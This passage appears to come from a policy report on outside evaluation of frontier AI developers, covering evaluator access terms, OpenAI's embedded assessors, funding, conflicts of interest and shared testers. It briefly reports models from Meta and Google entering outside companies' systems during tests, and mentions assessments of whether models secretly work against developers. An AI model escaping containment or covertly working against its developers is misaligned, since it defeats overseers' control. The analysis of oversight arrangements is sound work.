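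| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Comparable to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio publishes its own reports on OpenAI's models but needs permission to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. An evaluator's independence can therefore vary by contract. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review.

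*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI started by publishing its own terms for outside assessors on 22 September. The terms set out four areas and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. A delay gives a developer time to close a security hole before attackers hear of it, but a company could also use it to release a model before an awkward report comes out. A fixed deadline would keep most of the benefit and reduce that risk.

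OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they have the following tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage in which a model learns from rewards. It will separately assess the company's monitoring.
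- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of models after training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

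Information from conversations has stricter rules. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it another way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, but also give it some control over evidence against itself.

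Critics compared the programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

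Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives OpenAI credit for choosing capable assessors when nobody was forcing it to, but agrees that the access falls short of the pledge. He also questions Goodfire's role, which looks to him like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well make models safer, but outsiders should not count it as an independent check the way they would Apollo's reports.

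METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two companies share an evaluator without having negotiated with each other. This could become a form of joint testing, but the assignments differ too much to compare their results directly. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities only within one training run and the agreed access. Asking the same core questions at both companies, with the same kind of access, would make the results more comparable.

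### How much bargaining power evaluators have

A neutral leader's most serious weakness is that the developer controls its access. For example, when METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, the three investigators first got two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to examine that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

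Evaluators can respond by publishing the conditions they worked under. AEF-1 includes questions for them about access, time and conflicts of interest, and the public learned from SecureBio's answers that it had only four business days with Astra. Such disclosure lets readers give a rushed test less weight, but it doesn't give the evaluator more time.

Refusing poor terms might work better if several evaluators did it together. A developer can easily replace one group that insists on 20 days but would struggle to replace all the credible ones. Evaluators compete for access and funding, though, so an agreement to refuse work would need its own antitrust advice. A developer with no legal duty to use outside evaluators could also do without them.

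Public attention appears to have improved some terms already. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Within days, Anthropic announced METR's publication rights, and a person familiar with the talks said the company had become more open in them. The timing doesn't prove that publicity changed Anthropic's mind, but a company that has publicly promised employee-like access has more to lose by offering much less.

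Employees can be important sources because they know where an evaluator should look. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. A written rule protecting honest answers to authorised evaluators would help regardless of which account is right.

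A neutral body has even less influence over a company that does not want to work with it. METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement, but only because anyone could download the models. SpaceXAI was not among the four companies in METR's pilot, and METR could not penalize companies that stayed out.

### Money and people

Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture but has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. This protects the non-profits from financial pressure from Anthropic, but donors then pay for a service that benefits a very rich company. A non-profit that relies on donations may also struggle to expand as quickly as the developers do. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model".

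A common fund like the one described earlier would give evaluators a steadier income, but developers could still jointly cut their contributions after a bad report unless they had committed the money for several years.

Qualified people may be harder to find than money. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR had only 20 employees when TIME profiled it in 2024. Anthropic has admitted a team of six from METR, and if six developers each admitted a team that size, 36 people would be needed. The letter's condition that every company admit several evaluators would multiply that number.

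People with the right skills have often worked for a developer or know someone who does. METR disclosed in one report that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that experts' careers have probably crossed.

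Excluding everyone with a connection to AI developers would leave few evaluators, so disclosure and limits on who works on which project are more realistic. METR has adopted a conflict of interest policy that weighs skills against possible bias, and OpenAI's protocol includes disclosures and cooling-off periods. Evaluators could also recruit more people from universities, government and other safety-critical industries, though they would need time to learn how frontier models work.

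### One fault, several developers

A contractor that tests models for several companies can repeat the same mistake with every client. In 2026, models from Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems during tests with the same contractor, the AI security firm Irregular. Such a contractor has good reason to reuse its software, network settings and instructions. If a supposedly sealed test environment has a route to the internet, one client's model after another may find it.

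Sharing a tester can lower the chance that a serious containment fault affects at least one developer but raise the chance that it affects all of them. Suppose five developers each use a different tester, and each tester independently has a 5% chance of such a fault during the year. The chance that at least one developer is affected is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the chance that all five are affected is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. If all five use one tester with the same 5% chance of a fault, and the fault affects every client, both chances are 5%.

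Under these assumptions, a common tester makes accidents rarer but larger, and the expected number of affected developers is 0.25 in either case. In practice, a common tester could do better than this, because it would have more experience and could afford stronger security. Separate testers are also less independent than the calculation assumes, since they may use the same public software and hire from the same small group.

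Measurement errors can spread similarly. If a shared tester used poor instructions that kept models from showing their full cyber skills, it would underestimate every client's model, and the results would look reassuringly consistent. Separate testers would be more likely to get different results, which would be a reason to investigate.

A joint scheme can reduce this danger and keep most of the advantages of a common tester. A second organisation could repeat a sample of the tests with its own software, and outsiders could try to break out of the test environment before any frontier model runs in it. When something goes wrong, a common tester should have to stop similar tests and warn all its clients at once. This warning is an advantage of sharing a tester, because a company with a separate tester may hear about a fault only when a competitor discloses it.

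### Starting a scheme and keeping it going

METR did most of what an entrepreneurial leader does in its four-company pilot. It proposed the design, negotiated the agreements and carried out the assessments with its supporters' money. The pilot fits Moravcsik's account of when outsiders matter well, because METR could see non-public information that the four companies had commercial and legal reasons not to show one another.

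METR also started with advantages that a new body would lack. By March 2023, almost three years before the pilot, it had worked with OpenAI on GPT-4 and with Anthropic on an early Claude model. It kept assessing models until the pilot, so at least those two companies knew how it handled their secrets. The pilot is therefore better evidence that a trusted evaluator can add companies to those it already works with than that a new consortium could recruit rivals.

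In the embedded programmes, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI made the promises, chose the evaluators and set most of the terms, while the evaluators supplied the expertise and tried to improve the conditions. Within five weeks, Amodei's commitment gave METR deeper access than it had obtained on its own in the preceding years. But each company also set its own limits, and neither has to follow the other's.

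Neutral bodies are good at designing and running tests, and METR has shown that one can broker an agreement. With donor support, they can fund the start of a modest scheme, but probably not several teams inside every frontier developer. They have almost no power to impose consequences on developers that refuse. METR wants to assess companies periodically, so it will have to ask for access again from companies that have read its first assessments of them.
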